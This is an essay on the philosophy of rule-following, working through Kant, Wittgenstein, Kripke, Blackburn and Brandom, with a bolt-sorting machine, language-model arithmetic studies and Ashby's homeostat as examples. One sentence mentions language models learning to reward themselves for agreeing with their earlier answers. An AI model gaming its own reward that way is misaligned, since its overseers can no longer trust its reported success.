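# Whether artificial systems could set their own criteria of correctness and objects

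## What it means for a machine to set its own criteria

A machine that sorts, predicts or answers questions can get things right or wrong, and it treats its surroundings as a collection of separate things of various kinds. Philosophers, cyberneticians and AI researchers have long disagreed about where the standards for correctness and for dividing up the surroundings come from. Some hold that these standards always trace back to the people who design, train and use the machine, while others hold that a machine with the right organisation could supply them itself. The dispute draws on Kant's account of how a mind comes to have objects at all, Wittgenstein's remarks about following a rule, and several decades of machines that researchers built partly to see how much a designer can leave out.

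Suppose a factory wants to sort bolts from washers. Its engineers mount a camera over a conveyor belt, next to a coil that gives a pulse whenever metal passes, to trigger the camera. They train a program on a few thousand labelled parts and score it on how many it sends to the correct bin. It reaches a perfect score, but when a new delivery arrives, it starts putting stainless-steel bolts in with the washers. In the training batch, every bolt happened to be carbon steel, which responds strongly to a magnet, and every washer was a grade of stainless steel that hardly responds. The program relied on the height of the coil's pulse, so it was sorting the parts by their magnetic response, a property nobody had mentioned.

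The engineers reasonably call this a mistake, but it is one only because the factory sells boxes of bolts and so needs the parts sorted by shape. Nothing in the coil or the program favours shape. Sorting by shape and sorting by magnetic response put every training part in the same bin, so both get the same training score. If the owner moved into scrap recovery, where the two steels have to go to different furnaces, the same machine, unaltered, would be sorting correctly.

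It is also unclear what counts as one "part". Two slightly magnetised bolts that cling together pass the coil as one lump and give one pulse, though an inspector counts two parts. If a washer slips onto the shank of a bolt, the inspector may again count two, while a customer who orders bolts with washers fitted would count one. The machine counts whatever gives one pulse as one part. An engineer settled that when adjusting the coil, probably without thinking of it as a decision about what things there are.

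### The basic terms

A *criterion of correctness* is the standard by which an output, act or judgement counts as right or wrong. For example, the word "green" applies correctly to an object if and only if the object is green. The criterion for the left-hand bin might be "is a bolt" or "is strongly magnetic". The problem at the factory is that the engineers use the first criterion, while the program's behaviour fits the second.

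*Normativity* is the fact that something can succeed or fail, or be right or wrong, rather than merely happen. A stone that rolls downhill gets nothing wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether calling a use of a word "correct" already implies that someone ought to use it that way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) describes the dispute. Paul Boghossian and others argue that if "green" means green, it follows directly that a speaker ought to apply it in some ways and not in others. Their opponents reply that "correct" here only divides uses of the word into two classes, such as the true and the false. Someone who calls a red thing green has said something false, they argue, but it takes a further premise to show that she has done something she ought not to do. This reply matters for machines because it is easy to show that a machine's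 outputs fall into two classes, but that leaves open whether the machine ought to do anything.

The kind of "ought" matters too. An instrumental norm tells an agent how to reach a goal, and it applies only to an agent with that goal. In an example the entry borrows from the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, you ought to heat the hut if you want to make it habitable. "Sort by shape if you want boxes of bolts to sell" is also instrumental, and the goal seems to belong to the factory rather than the machine. A constitutive rule, by contrast, must be in force for the activity to take place at all. The ban on spearing an opponent with the stick is partly constitutive of ice hockey.

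A *criterion for objects* is the standard a system uses to count something as one thing, as the same thing later, and as a thing of some kind. Philosophers call a noun that carries such a standard a sortal. "Horse" and "book" are sortals, but "red" is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sortals* collects the classic examples. Gottlob Frege pointed out that the same thing on the table is one deck or fifty-two cards, depending on what one is counting. Spinoza observed that a person holding a penny and a dollar will not think of the number two until he calls them both by one name, such as "coin".

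One part of this standard can be met without the others. People can often count the things in a region knowing only that items in entirely separate places are distinct. That knowledge doesn't settle whether overlapping items are distinct or whether something is the same item tomorrow. The coil, for example, counts parts, but if a washer drops off the belt and someone throws it back on, nothing in the machine marks it as the same washer. David Wiggins gave the opposite case. The concept of a crown lets people settle whether this crown is the same as that one, but there is no definite answer to how many crowns the Pope has on his head, because the Pope's crown consists of crowns. So a machine might take over one part of a criterion for objects while its designers still supply the rest.

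*Intentionality* is the property of being about something, and has no special connection with intending to do things. Speaks's *Intentionality* (2007) gives as examples a belief about the weather in South Bend, the blue stripe that stands for the river there on a map, and the needle of a petrol gauge. The stripe has *derived intentionality* because it is about the river only through the way people draw and read maps. *Original intentionality* is aboutness that does not derive from anyone's interpretation or purpose, and human thought is the usual candidate. Daniel Dennett rejects any sharp distinction between the two, arguing that the original kind is itself a product of natural selection.

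Aboutness and correctness are linked because a signal that is about something can be wrong about it. The pulse height varies with magnetic response by physical law, so it carries information about magnetism whatever anybody thinks, but it has no function as a sign of magnetism and so cannot fail at it. It can mislead only as a sign of bolts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intentionality gives the philosopher Ruth Millikan's argument that a device can misrepresent something only if it can malfunction, and can malfunction only if it has a function. The entry adds that artefacts get their functions from someone's intentions. If a machine can get a function only in this way, every error the sorting machine makes is an error by its engineers' standards.

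### Four senses of "setting"

The claim that a machine sets its own criteria may mean any of four very different things: that the machine produces a criterion nobody wrote down, chooses among several, revises one after failure, or is bound by one.

The sorting machine produced a criterion, because its stored numbers contain a boundary between strong and weak magnetic response that no engineer put there. Learning systems do this routinely, so in this fairly uninteresting sense, machines can set their own criteria.

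A program could choose whether to sort by outline, weight or pulse height by trying each for an hour and keeping whichever causes the fewest jams. But "fewest jams" is also a criterion, which an engineer supplied.

To revise how it sorts, a machine needs a signal that it has failed. An operator might put the stainless bolts back on the belt with corrected labels, after which the program comes to rely less on the pulse and more on the outline. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) distinguishes between whether a system evaluates its own behaviour and whether the criteria for that evaluation come from the system. Supervised learning, the method used at the factory, has neither, because correctness is determined by comparison with labels that people provide. A controller that steers towards a target evaluates itself by continuously measuring its error, but someone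 else chose the target. Reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward, goes further by evaluating whole courses of action by their effects, including delayed ones, but the designers still write the reward function.

Rafiee and Sutton group large language models with supervised learning, as systems that cannot evaluate their own outputs without outside signals. That seems too strong for models that check and correct a draft before answering. But training them to check also used outside signals, so the point that their criteria come from outside still holds.

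In the demanding sense, a system is bound by a criterion, meaning that its lapses count as lapses for the system itself. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, distinguishes being governed by a norm from merely being open to evaluation against it, and compares a courtroom recording with a witness. Both may give the same accurate account of where the defendant was. A listener can check the recording for accuracy, but only the witness has an obligation to keep or break. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) similarly distinguishes a thin normativity, which covers any system whose outputs someone can assess, from a stronger kind that involves accountability and justification. On that account, moral responsibility requires an agent that can endorse, revise and answer for what it does.

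The sorting machine has only the thin kind, because it produced a criterion but is not bound by it. Suppose the coil warms up during the afternoon and its pulses weaken, so that the less magnetic bolts fall below the boundary and go in with the washers. These are errors by the morning's grouping, but the machine does not register them as errors, and nothing it could do next would count as correcting them. An engineer who wants to call the afternoon's sorting wrong has to apply the morning's standard herself. This is the problem Wittgenstein had in mind when he objected to rules under which whatever seems right is right.

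Sarma proposes that for criteria to bind a system, it must treat some boundaries as off limits, whatever the benefits of crossing them. It must also have an alarm that halts its processing when such a boundary is threatened, without first calculating whether halting is worthwhile. Sarma argues that language models trained on human preferences can have neither, because training compresses every value into a single score and maximising that score determines everything the system does.

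The last step is open to doubt. Training maximises a score, but the finished network does not use that score when it runs, and engineers can build a hard stop around the network. Sarma gives the example of an autopilot in a storm that keeps optimising through contradictory instrument readings when a human pilot would break off, but real airliner autopilots commonly disconnect when their airspeed readings disagree. Sarma could answer that the disconnection is a rule the engineers wrote and not a norm the autopilot holds, and this seems right. But then the ability to halt does not distinguish the pilot from the autopilot, which lacks whatever would make the norm its own.

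### Where a standard comes from and whose it is

A standard can be one's own even if it came from somebody else, so the origin of the autopilot's norm does not settle whether the norm is its own. A child learns from her parents how to add, which animals are dogs and that she should not lie, and these standards can become hers. Years later she may keep to the rule about lying when nobody is watching, correct a mistake in her father's addition, and drop the rule about elbows on the table because she can see no point in it. The causal origin of a standard is therefore distinct from its authority, meaning who has the standing to apply it, contest it and change it.

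A criterion can also originate in a machine and still have no authority. No person thought of the magnetic criterion, so in one sense it originated in the machine. But the engineers can train it away overnight, and nothing in the machine would count as giving way to them.

*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) conflates the two matters in arguing that AI systems are tools and not agents. One of its reasons is that such systems get their "intentions" from outside, but this is equally true of children. Another is that manufacturers and operators modify a system whenever it fails to serve its purpose. This reason is stronger because it concerns who has final authority. But parents also correct children for years, so what matters is presumably whether the one corrected can come to accept the correction for a reason, dispute it, or apply it to the person who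 gave it. The paper is right that chatbots are unpredictable because developers deliberately built in random parameters, and this randomness doesn't give them criteria of their own. Putting dice inside the sorting machine would make its groupings harder to predict, but it wouldn't make them any more the machine's own.

### What a designer can fix

"The designer decided it" can refer to five different decisions. The sorting machine took over only part of one of them, because the engineers chose the readings it worked from.

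| What a designer can fix | What it settles | In the sorting machine |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Which differences in the world can affect the machine at all | Engineers chose the camera and the coil |
| Features | Which measurements, computed from the sensor readings, the output depends on | Training settled on pulse height |
| Categories | What counts as one thing, and which kinds of thing there are | Engineers fixed one pulse per part and two bins |
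| Scoring rule | What counts as doing well | Engineers chose agreement with their labels |
| Rule that changes the scoring rule | When and how the standard of success may itself change | The machine has none; engineers rewrite the score by hand |

Sensors come at the top because everything else depends on them. Without the coil, no amount of training could have produced a magnetic grouping. A robot's body belongs here too, because, as Rafiee and Sutton note, sensor placement and joint structure limit how a machine can explore and therefore what it can perceive. The scoring rule takes many forms, including labels, goals, cost functions and rewards, and researchers have made it less rigid by computing rewards from the learner's own progress. Rafiee and Sutton consider this a step towards a system having its own standards, but not full autonomy.

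The rule that changes the scoring rule is the hardest to attribute to either the machine or its designer. Researchers who build programs to write stories or make art faced this problem early, because a program that pursues its programmer's goals does not seem very creative. *A guided journey through non-interactive automatic story generation* (2021) reports two proposals. Simo Linkola and colleagues propose programs that can reflect on their own creative process and adjust it, so that the results escape the programmer's control. Dan Ventura suggests stacking levels, with each higher level improving the one below, to put more distance between the system and its original designer. However many levels there are, somebody still writes the rule for the top one, though the child did not write her own top level either.

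### The two views

Those who trace every criterion to designers and users argue that a machine's states are physical events, and that no physical event is right or wrong until someone brings a standard to it. On their view, anything inside the machine that looks like a standard is just another mechanism. It counts as a standard only because of the purposes of the people who put it there or keep the machine running, and when it conflicts with those purposes, people repair it. The same holds for objects, since one pulse stands for one part only because somebody wanted parts. John Searle's 1980 argument that running a program is not enough for understanding is the best-known support for this view.

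Those who think a machine could be the source of its own criteria reply that human beings are physical too, and that evolution, parents and schools supplied everything they began with. If this ruled out having standards of one's own, nobody would have any. People make a standard their own by noticing and correcting their lapses, even when this is to their disadvantage, by changing the standard for reasons, and by letting things in the world prove them wrong. These conditions concern how a system is organised, and they do not require a particular material or rule out a maker. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) presents a similar but more modest view. Simple artefacts take their meaning from their role in human practices, whereas AI systems can develop without depending directly on their creators, and the distinctions they draw may give their internal states a sort of meaning that people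 do not know about and that does not serve human purposes. On this view, the magnetic grouping was a small start, but the machine had no stake in whether a part had gone into the wrong bin.

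## Giving oneself a rule: Kant, Wittgenstein and Kripke

Immanuel Kant thought that people supply their own standards both when they perceive objects and when they decide what they ought to do. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he held that the mind perceives an object by combining what the senses give it, a process he called synthesis. Someone walking round a house, for example, sees a door, then a side wall, then a chimney, and takes them all to belong to one house, although her senses gave her only a succession of views. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's View of the Mind and Consciousness of Self*, he thought three kinds of combining were necessary: the mind has to arrange what it senses in space and time, connect the present view with other views, and recognise the result under a concept.

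Kant compared looking over a house with watching a ship drift downstream. The viewer's sensations come one after another in both cases. She could have started with the chimney and finished with the door, so she doesn't think the house changed while she looked. She could not have seen the drifting ship lower down the river first, so she takes the change in her view to be a change in the ship. To tell the cases apart, she needs a rule about which sequences must come in the order they do, and no sensation contains that rule. Kant called the most general concepts behind such rules categories, and they include cause and substance. Substance is the idea of something that lasts while its states change. In another of Kant's examples, a philosopher works out the weight of smoke by subtracting the weight of the ash from the weight of the wood. He assumes that the material survived the fire, though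 he never saw it do so.

Kant asked what right anyone has to apply the categories, since nobody could have learned them from experience. He answered that without them there would be no experience of objects to learn from.

In the sorting machine, a camera image and a pulse from the coil arrive together. Kant would have called this kind of link association, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant* describes as mainly passive, in contrast to synthesis. If two bolts cling together and the camera shows two outlines while the coil gives one pulse, the machine cannot settle whether one thing went past or two. On Kant's view, more sensors would not help. The machine would need rules for combining readings into things and would have to apply them itself. Richard Evans later tried to build a program that does this.

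### Being bound by one's own law

Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) applies the idea to conduct. A man short of money considers borrowing some and promising to repay it, knowing that he can't. Kant asks whether the man could want everyone in need to act on the same principle. If they did, nobody would believe such promises or lend money because of them, so the principle fails. The moral law forbids the promise however much the man wants the money, and it comes from his own reason, not from a king, a god or his desires. Kant called this autonomy, or giving the law to oneself.

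Someone who merely does as he pleases answers to nobody else, just like someone who sets his own rule. But he can't break his own rule, because he drops it whenever it conflicts with what he wants. Similarly, a thermostat that always resets its target to the current room temperature never misses the target, because it doesn't really have one.

Elizabeth Anscombe objected in 1958 that the idea of legislating for oneself is absurd, because a legislator needs power over those who must obey. She wrote that one might as well call every personal decision a vote with a majority of one to nil. Kant's defenders can answer that people who legislate for themselves don't choose what the law requires. Kant himself had written that a lawgiver can be the author of an obligation without being the author of the law. If so, a machine could be bound by standards as its own even if its designers had supplied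 all of them, while the power to rewrite its standards might leave it without any that bind it.

### The diary

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains the best-known argument that a standard needs something beyond the person who applies it. In section 258, someone wants to keep a diary about a recurring sensation. He can't define it in words, and it has no outward signs. He concentrates on the sensation, says "S" to himself, and from then on writes "S" on each day it occurs. When he writes "S" again a week later, he is right if the sensation is the same, but all he has to go on is that it seems the same. Wittgenstein comments that whatever seems right to him will then be right, which only means that we can't talk about "right" here.

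The diarist's memory of what S was like may not help him. A few sections later, Wittgenstein compares checking one memory against another of the same kind to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure its reports are true. On one reading, the problem is that the diarist can't verify his memory. On a stronger reading, his original act of concentration never fixed what would count as the same sensation, so there is nothing for him to remember rightly or wrongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* warns that every reading of the argument is controversial, including its own.

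Other people can inspect a machine's inner states, but not the diarist's sensations. Suppose a program prints "S" whenever an internal reading returns to its first value. An engineer can look up both values and find that the reading was 4.12 the first time and is 4.15 now. But she still has to decide whether 4.15 is close enough to count as the same, which she can't do from the two numbers alone. Inspecting the machine gives her facts the diarist's friends could never get, but it doesn't give her a criterion of correctness.

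### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke turned Wittgenstein's remarks into a general challenge in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has added many numbers in her life, all of them below 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that the answer should have been 5, because by "plus" she has always meant another function, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57

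x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has ever done fits both functions. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, the sceptic agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, and doubts only that she used "plus" to mean the sum. He also grants that she remembers perfectly and knows everything about her own mind and behaviour. If she still can't find a fact about her past that shows she meant plus, he says, no such fact exists.

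She might reply that she learned a general procedure for adding two numbers, which is to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. But she has only ever counted small heaps too. Perhaps by "count" she meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it in the usual way, unless it was made by joining two heaps and at least one of them had 57 or more marbles. In that case, the answer is 5. Any further instruction she cites to explain the last one can be reinterpreted in the same way.

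Kripke says that an answer must cite a fact that makes it true that she meant plus and not quus. It must also show why 125 is what she ought to say, given what she meant, and not just that she will say it.

Suppose engineers train a network on every pair of numbers from 0 to 56, which makes 57 × 57 = 3,249 sums. Training adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels. Plus and quus give the same labels for all these pairs, so the adjustments are the same whichever function the engineers had in mind. They then freeze the network and ask it for 68 + 57. Even if they wanted addition, an output of 5 would be consistent with everything in the training set. An output of 125 would fit addition, but it would also fit a function that departs from addition only at 1,000.

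In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the argument to language models. The models they tested on addition were almost always right when the numbers were as long as those in training, but accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Many of the six published remedies they examined improved accuracy on longer numbers, but none removed the collapse. In another test, the researchers gave models an explicit rule for adding column by column and asked them to write down every step. The accuracy of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, fell from 90% on five-digit numbers to 39% on 35-digit numbers. Even at five digits, it carried out the rule correctly in only 24 of its 90 correct sums.

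The plus/quus problem doesn't predict such a collapse, although Barman and colleagues say it does. The same sceptical argument applies to people, who can still add numbers they have never seen. If a model added million-digit numbers perfectly, its answers would fit addition and a quus-like rule that departs from it at larger numbers equally well. Barman and colleagues also name only fairly small models, and accept that tools or closer supervision of the steps might help models add larger numbers. Their more telling result is that a right answer is weak evidence of which rule produced it.

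One of their experiments comes closer to testing whether a model can fall short of a rule it has stated itself. In one word problem, a woman gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. The model has to write the general formula, (a − b − c)d, and then apply that formula to a new story with different numbers. Qwen3-32B wrote the correct formula for 191 problems. It then solved 181 of the matching new problems, but only 90 when the researchers made the numbers much more extreme. In the other 101 cases, its answer was wrong by the formula it had just written. But the researchers, not the model, compared the answer with the formula and counted the mismatch as a failure.

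### Kripke's argument about machines

Wittgenstein had already noticed that people think about machines in two ways, as physical objects and as symbols for ways of moving. In sections 193 and 194 of the *Investigations*, he remarks that anyone who knows how a machine works tends to feel that its future movements are already inside it. A drawing of two meshed gears seems to show that when one turns left, the other must turn right. Real gears can bend, snap or melt, but someone using the drawing forgets this because she is treating the machine as a symbol, and the "must" applies only to the symbol.

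Kripke uses this distinction against a natural reply to his sceptic. Suppose the woman says she could build an adding machine that embodies what she means by "plus", and that its answer to 68 + 57 would settle the matter. Kripke asks what she means by the machine. If she means its program, written out as instructions or thought of as an abstract object, the instructions have to be interpreted, and the sceptic can interpret them in a non-standard way, as he did with "count".

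So she must mean the physical device, which is finite. If it has eight-digit registers, it gives no answer for nine-digit numbers, and infinitely many functions match all its outputs but differ on larger numbers. She could say how it would behave with longer registers, but then she is relying on her own idea of how to extend it.

The device can also break down, and when its gears slip or its wires melt, it gives answers that are not sums. To read the intended function from its behaviour, she has to leave those answers out. But a slipping gear is a physical event like any other, and nothing about it marks it as a breakdown. A designer with unusual aims might have wanted the gear to slip at that moment. Whether the machine has malfunctioned therefore depends on the program its designer intended, and she can't learn that from the machine alone. Feser (2012), in *kripke contra computationalism*,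 adds that under an eccentric enough program, a gear would be malfunctioning if it failed to stick.

An adding chip whose carry connection has failed gives 28 for 19 + 19, because it adds each column and drops the carried 1. The chip would be faulty in an accountant's office, but it would work correctly for clerks enciphering messages by hand, who often left out the carry deliberately. Blackburn (1984), in *The Individual Strikes Back*, makes the same point about calculators in general. A machine that was supposed to add but has a hardware fault can be identical to one built to compute the bent function, which strongly suggests that the standard comes from outside the machine.

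Kripke's argument applies to a machine's designer as well as to the machine. Her intention to build an adder is also a finite state of a finite being, so the sceptic can ask what makes it an intention to build an adder and not a quadder. Some readers conclude that machines get their criteria from people, who have criteria of their own, but these readers have to explain why the argument doesn't apply to human intentions. Some philosophers hold that meaning something is a basic fact that nobody can explain in other terms. Kripke thought this desperate, because it leaves the supposed state a mystery. The view also gives no way to find out whether a machine could be in that state.

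### Dispositions

The most discussed reply is that the woman means plus because she is disposed to answer with the sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out three problems with this reply. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to add them. If she regularly forgets to carry and says that 19 + 19 is 28, the account implies that she is correctly following a different rule. Finally, the sceptic asked what she should say, and a disposition determines only what she will say.

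Blackburn answers the first problem by comparing the woman's disposition to the brittleness of a glass. The glass would break if someone struck it on a rock near Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay before it got there. Similarly, he suggests, the woman has an extended disposition to give whatever answer she would reach by repeating her usual procedure often enough. Paul Boghossian objects that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still be the same glass, while she would need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. With a brain like that she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this doesn't mean that she has the potential to become world champion.

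Blackburn's suggestion works better for some machines than for people. An adding chip is a row of identical stages joined by carry connections, so an engineer can extend it by attaching more stages. A trained network has no such obvious extension, because its thousands of weights have no repeating unit to copy.

The second problem is harder to solve. Jared Warren proposed in 2020 that the woman means plus if, under normal conditions, she gives the sum in the overwhelming majority of cases. Conditions are normal when nothing, such as drink or exhaustion, interferes with her thinking. For a chip, the normal conditions are presumably the voltages and temperatures on its data sheet. But the chip with no carry connection reliably gives 28 at all of them. One must already know that the chip is an adder to say that the missing connection interferes with its working. The Stanford Encyclopedia of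 Philosophy raises the same objection to Warren's account of people, that he can't rule out every bent function without assuming that she means plus. Guardo (2023), in *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein's Challenge*, thinks that the whole approach has more serious problems than its many supporters realise, because they have not understood how general the sceptic's challenge is.

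David Lewis tried to settle whether she meant plus or quus by appealing to the world instead of the speaker. He argued that adding 68 and 57 is going on in the same way as before, while quadding them is doing something different, so plus is the better candidate for what she meant. Engineers rely on something similar when they hope that a network will learn the simplest rule that fits its data. But the factory's sorting machine also learned a simple rule, based on the height of a single pulse, and that rule was wrong by its owners' standards. Simplicity may explain why a machine follows a rule without making that rule correct.

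### A practice of one

Blackburn agrees with Kripke that dispositions can't explain what being faithful to a rule consists in. But he thinks we can use them to identify which rule someone is following, if we look at more than the answers the person gives. For example, a foreman might tell a bricklayer to add bricks to a stack two at a time. If the bricklayer takes this to mean two at a time up to a thousand and four at a time after that, he may react quite differently to the order, perhaps because he can't carry four bricks. Machines can also have dispositions beyond the answers they give, such as a tendency to withdraw an answer and replace it.

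Suppose that one of the two no-carry chips checks its work by subtraction. It computes 19 + 19, gets 28, subtracts 19, gets 9 instead of 19, and withdraws the answer. The cipher clerk's chip has no such check and lets 28 stand. The two chips now differ in how they treat their own outputs. The sceptic can still say that, in the cipher office, the checking circuit would be the faulty part. Even so, we have more reason to prefer one description of a machine that detects and repairs its own mistakes than of a machine that only gives answers.

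Blackburn defends the diarist in a similar way. Wittgenstein's diarist writes "S" and does nothing with it, so it makes no difference whether he gets it right. If he used his entries to predict when other sensations would follow, some predictions would fail, and he could no longer believe that whatever seemed right was right. Blackburn also borrows Michael Dummett's example of a man alone on an island since birth who finds a Rubik's cube and learns to solve it. The islander can solve it whenever he wants and might look at his own diagrams when he gets stuck, so he seems to be following rules, whatever anyone else thinks of him. Colin McGinn argued in 1984 that the "custom" Wittgenstein had in mind requires many occasions, but not many people.

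A machine could keep such a diary. It might print "S" when a certain internal pattern occurs and use the entries to predict a drop in its battery voltage ten minutes later. When a prediction fails, it could either reclassify the pattern as not S or give up the rule that S always precedes a drop. It needs a policy for choosing between these, and the success of its predictions must also matter to it. Blackburn describes a practice as something in which success matters, and in most machines success matters only because a designer defined a score. Without some outside check, a policy of revising can also make success too easy, as with language models that learn to reward themselves for agreeing with their earlier answers.

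Hannah Ginsborg suggests that for a speaker to mean plus is to be disposed to give certain answers and to take each one as appropriate, without consulting any rule that says so. If a network gives 125 a probability of 97%, the figure measures only how strongly its training favours that output, not whether the network takes that answer as appropriate. A network trained on quus would give 5 the same probability.

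### The community

In the solution he offers on Wittgenstein's behalf, Kripke gives up looking for a fact about the individual. Members of a community say that someone means plus when her answers agree with theirs often enough and her mistakes are not bizarre. This helps them know, for example, which grocers they can trust to count out five apples. Kripke says that we can call an isolated islander a rule-follower, but that in doing so we take him into our community and apply our own tests to him.

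Blackburn replies that a community is finite too. No group of people has ever added numbers above a certain size, so everything they have done also fits some bent function, and the sceptic's argument should work against them if it works against one person. If Kripke says that the members simply see one another as meaning the same thing, then a single person can also see herself as meaning the same thing on Monday and on Tuesday. Blackburn also denies that agreement makes an answer correct. It might in an orchestra that had no score, where the only standard was harmony with the other players. But a person who still said that 68 + 57 is 125 would be right even if everyone else began to say it is 5.

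Several recent papers on language models adopt the community view. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) bases rule-following on public criteria and shared correction. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that a machine can match the patterns of arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because a rule-follower must belong to a practice in which others can evaluate, correct and justify what it does. But people constantly evaluate and correct language models, and the models can offer justifications when asked. Barman and colleagues draw a more useful distinction between a speaker, whom an ongoing practice holds to a rule, and a model under test, which faces only a benchmark, a fixed record of past judgements. This fairly describes the test but not a model in daily use, whose developers may retrain it after complaints.

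The grocer's electronic till is a harder case for Kripke. Its answers agree with ours, and its rare errors are not bizarre, so it passes his test for meaning plus. Yet a customer it overcharges complains to the grocer. Corrections go from people to the till, never the other way. Adding identical machines would not help, since ten copies of one network that agree on 125 confirm the answer no more than ten copies of the same newspaper confirm a story. This particular objection does not apply to machines that differ and have to settle on a common word, as in experiments where agents come to agree on names.

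Some philosophers think that one other person is enough to establish a standard of correctness. Claudine Verheggen, who builds on the work of Donald Davidson, argues that a thinker must be aware that she might be mistaken, and that she gets this awareness by talking with someone else about things they can both perceive. They need not use words in the same way, but they must be able to disagree and to settle the disagreement by checking the world they share. A till can't disagree with a customer in this sense. A chatbot that looks at a photograph and rejects its user's description of it comes closer, although it may give way as soon as the user insists.

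### Keeping score

Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) treats correction as a two-way relation. On his account, anyone who makes a claim takes on a commitment, and the other speakers keep a running score of what each person is committed to and entitled to say. Someone who says "this bolt is steel" is also committed to "this bolt is metal" and loses her entitlement to "this bolt is wood". She can earn entitlement to her original claim by looking, reasoning from other claims, or relying on someone trustworthy. A parrot trained to squawk "red" at red things makes no claim, because it draws no conclusions from "red" and rules nothing out by it.

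On the scorekeeping account, a whole community can be wrong. Each scorekeeper distinguishes what a speaker thinks she is committed to from what she is really committed to, given the facts as the scorekeeper sees them. A colleague who believes that the bolt is titanium will score "this bolt is steel" as a mistake even if everyone else in the factory accepts it. He may be wrong too, and others can score him in turn, so no one's assessment is final.

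Brandom's critics doubt that this answers Kripke. Unless meanings are assumed at the start, the scorekeepers have only noises and attitudes about which noises may follow which others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that this pattern, like any other, fits more than one interpretation.

A language model does much better than the parrot because it can infer "metal" from "steel", point out that a user has contradicted herself, and withdraw a claim when someone challenges it. But people usually hold someone else responsible for what it says. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for what its website chatbot had told a passenger about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. If Brandom is right that people create this kind of responsibility by how they treat one another,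 the tribunal was partly deciding the chatbot's status, not just reporting it. People could decide otherwise for later machines, but they would need some way to hold a machine accountable for what it had said earlier.

### Following a rule without interpreting it

John McDowell rejects the assumption Kripke's sceptic starts from, that whatever is in the woman's mind, such as a formula, an image or an instruction, needs an interpretation before it can determine what she should do. Any interpretation would then need another, without end. Kant had seen a version of this regress. He defined judgement as the capacity to tell whether something falls under a rule, and noted that a further rule for applying rules would itself require judgement. McDowell concludes, as he thinks Wittgenstein did, that understanding a rule is not a matter of interpreting it. For example, someone brought up among people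 who use signposts follows the arrow without interpreting it.

A network doesn't interpret its rule either. Given 68 and 57, it computes an output from its weights without considering what "plus" might mean. So if the woman and the network differ, it can't be because she acts without interpreting. McDowell would say that she has been trained into a custom. Engineers also speak of training a network, but they mean adjusting its weights to reduce an error score, whereas the woman's teachers gave her reasons and eventually expected her to give reasons back.

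The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the original question remains, since one can ask what makes 125 the correct answer without assuming that she interpreted anything. Alexander Miller, who defends McDowell here, says that nobody can explain custom and training without already talking about meaning and understanding. If he is right, nobody could write a specification for a machine that takes part in a custom. It wouldn't follow that no machine could take part in one, because children do, and their parents have no specification for them.

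## Machines that build their own sensors, from the 1940s to the 1990s

In the 1940s and 1950s, a few British researchers tried to build machines that could cope with situations nobody had foreseen. They worked in cybernetics, the study of how animals and machines control what they do through feedback. Some of their machines could change their own wiring, and one seems to have changed what it could detect.

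The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine of the first kind, the homeostat, in 1948. It had four identical units, each with a magnet on a pivot. The further a magnet swung from the centre, the more current its unit sent to the other three. These currents moved the other magnets, which changed the currents coming back. Depending on the strength and direction of the connections, the magnets either settled in the centre or swung further and further out.

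Each unit also had a switch with 25 positions, which changed the strength and direction of its connections. Ashby took the values for the positions from a published table of random numbers. If a magnet swung about 45° from the centre, a relay closed and the switch moved one position at a time until the magnet came back. The four switches gave 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. The machine went from one combination to the next, without working out which would help, and stayed at the first that kept the magnets within their limits.

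In one test, Ashby wired a single unit to itself and reversed a connection, so that the magnet ran away from the centre. The first new setting brought it back. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before a fourth worked. He also tried complications he hadn't thought of while building the machine, such as joining two magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together. The machine became unstable, then reached settings that worked with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, it became unstable again.

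An ordinary autopilot connected to the ailerons the wrong way round would keep making a small roll worse. Ashby pointed out that a homeostat with a gyroscope would change its connections until the plane flew level. But Ashby himself had decided that the magnets' positions had to stay within limits, and had set those limits. He could also add a standard of his own. In a training experiment, he decided that the second magnet should not move the same way as the first. He pushed the first magnet, and whenever the second moved the same way, he punished the machine by forcing a third to its extreme, which made the switches step. After he had done this twice, the second magnet moved the opposite way.

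### Growing an ear

The homeostat's switches changed how its parts affected one another but gave it no new way of detecting anything. Gordon Pask had run into the same limit with a light show that adapted to musicians, because it detected their playing only through a microphone and filters he had designed. He and his friend Stafford Beer, who worked in the steel industry, wanted a material that would organise itself.

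Beer ruled out electronics because someone would have to design every part in detail. Bird and Di Paolo recount in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines* that he fed iron filings to water fleas so he could influence them with magnets, but the fleas didn't eat all the filings, and the leftovers eventually disrupted the colony. He then tried millions of single-celled organisms that respond to light, but they tended to lie still.

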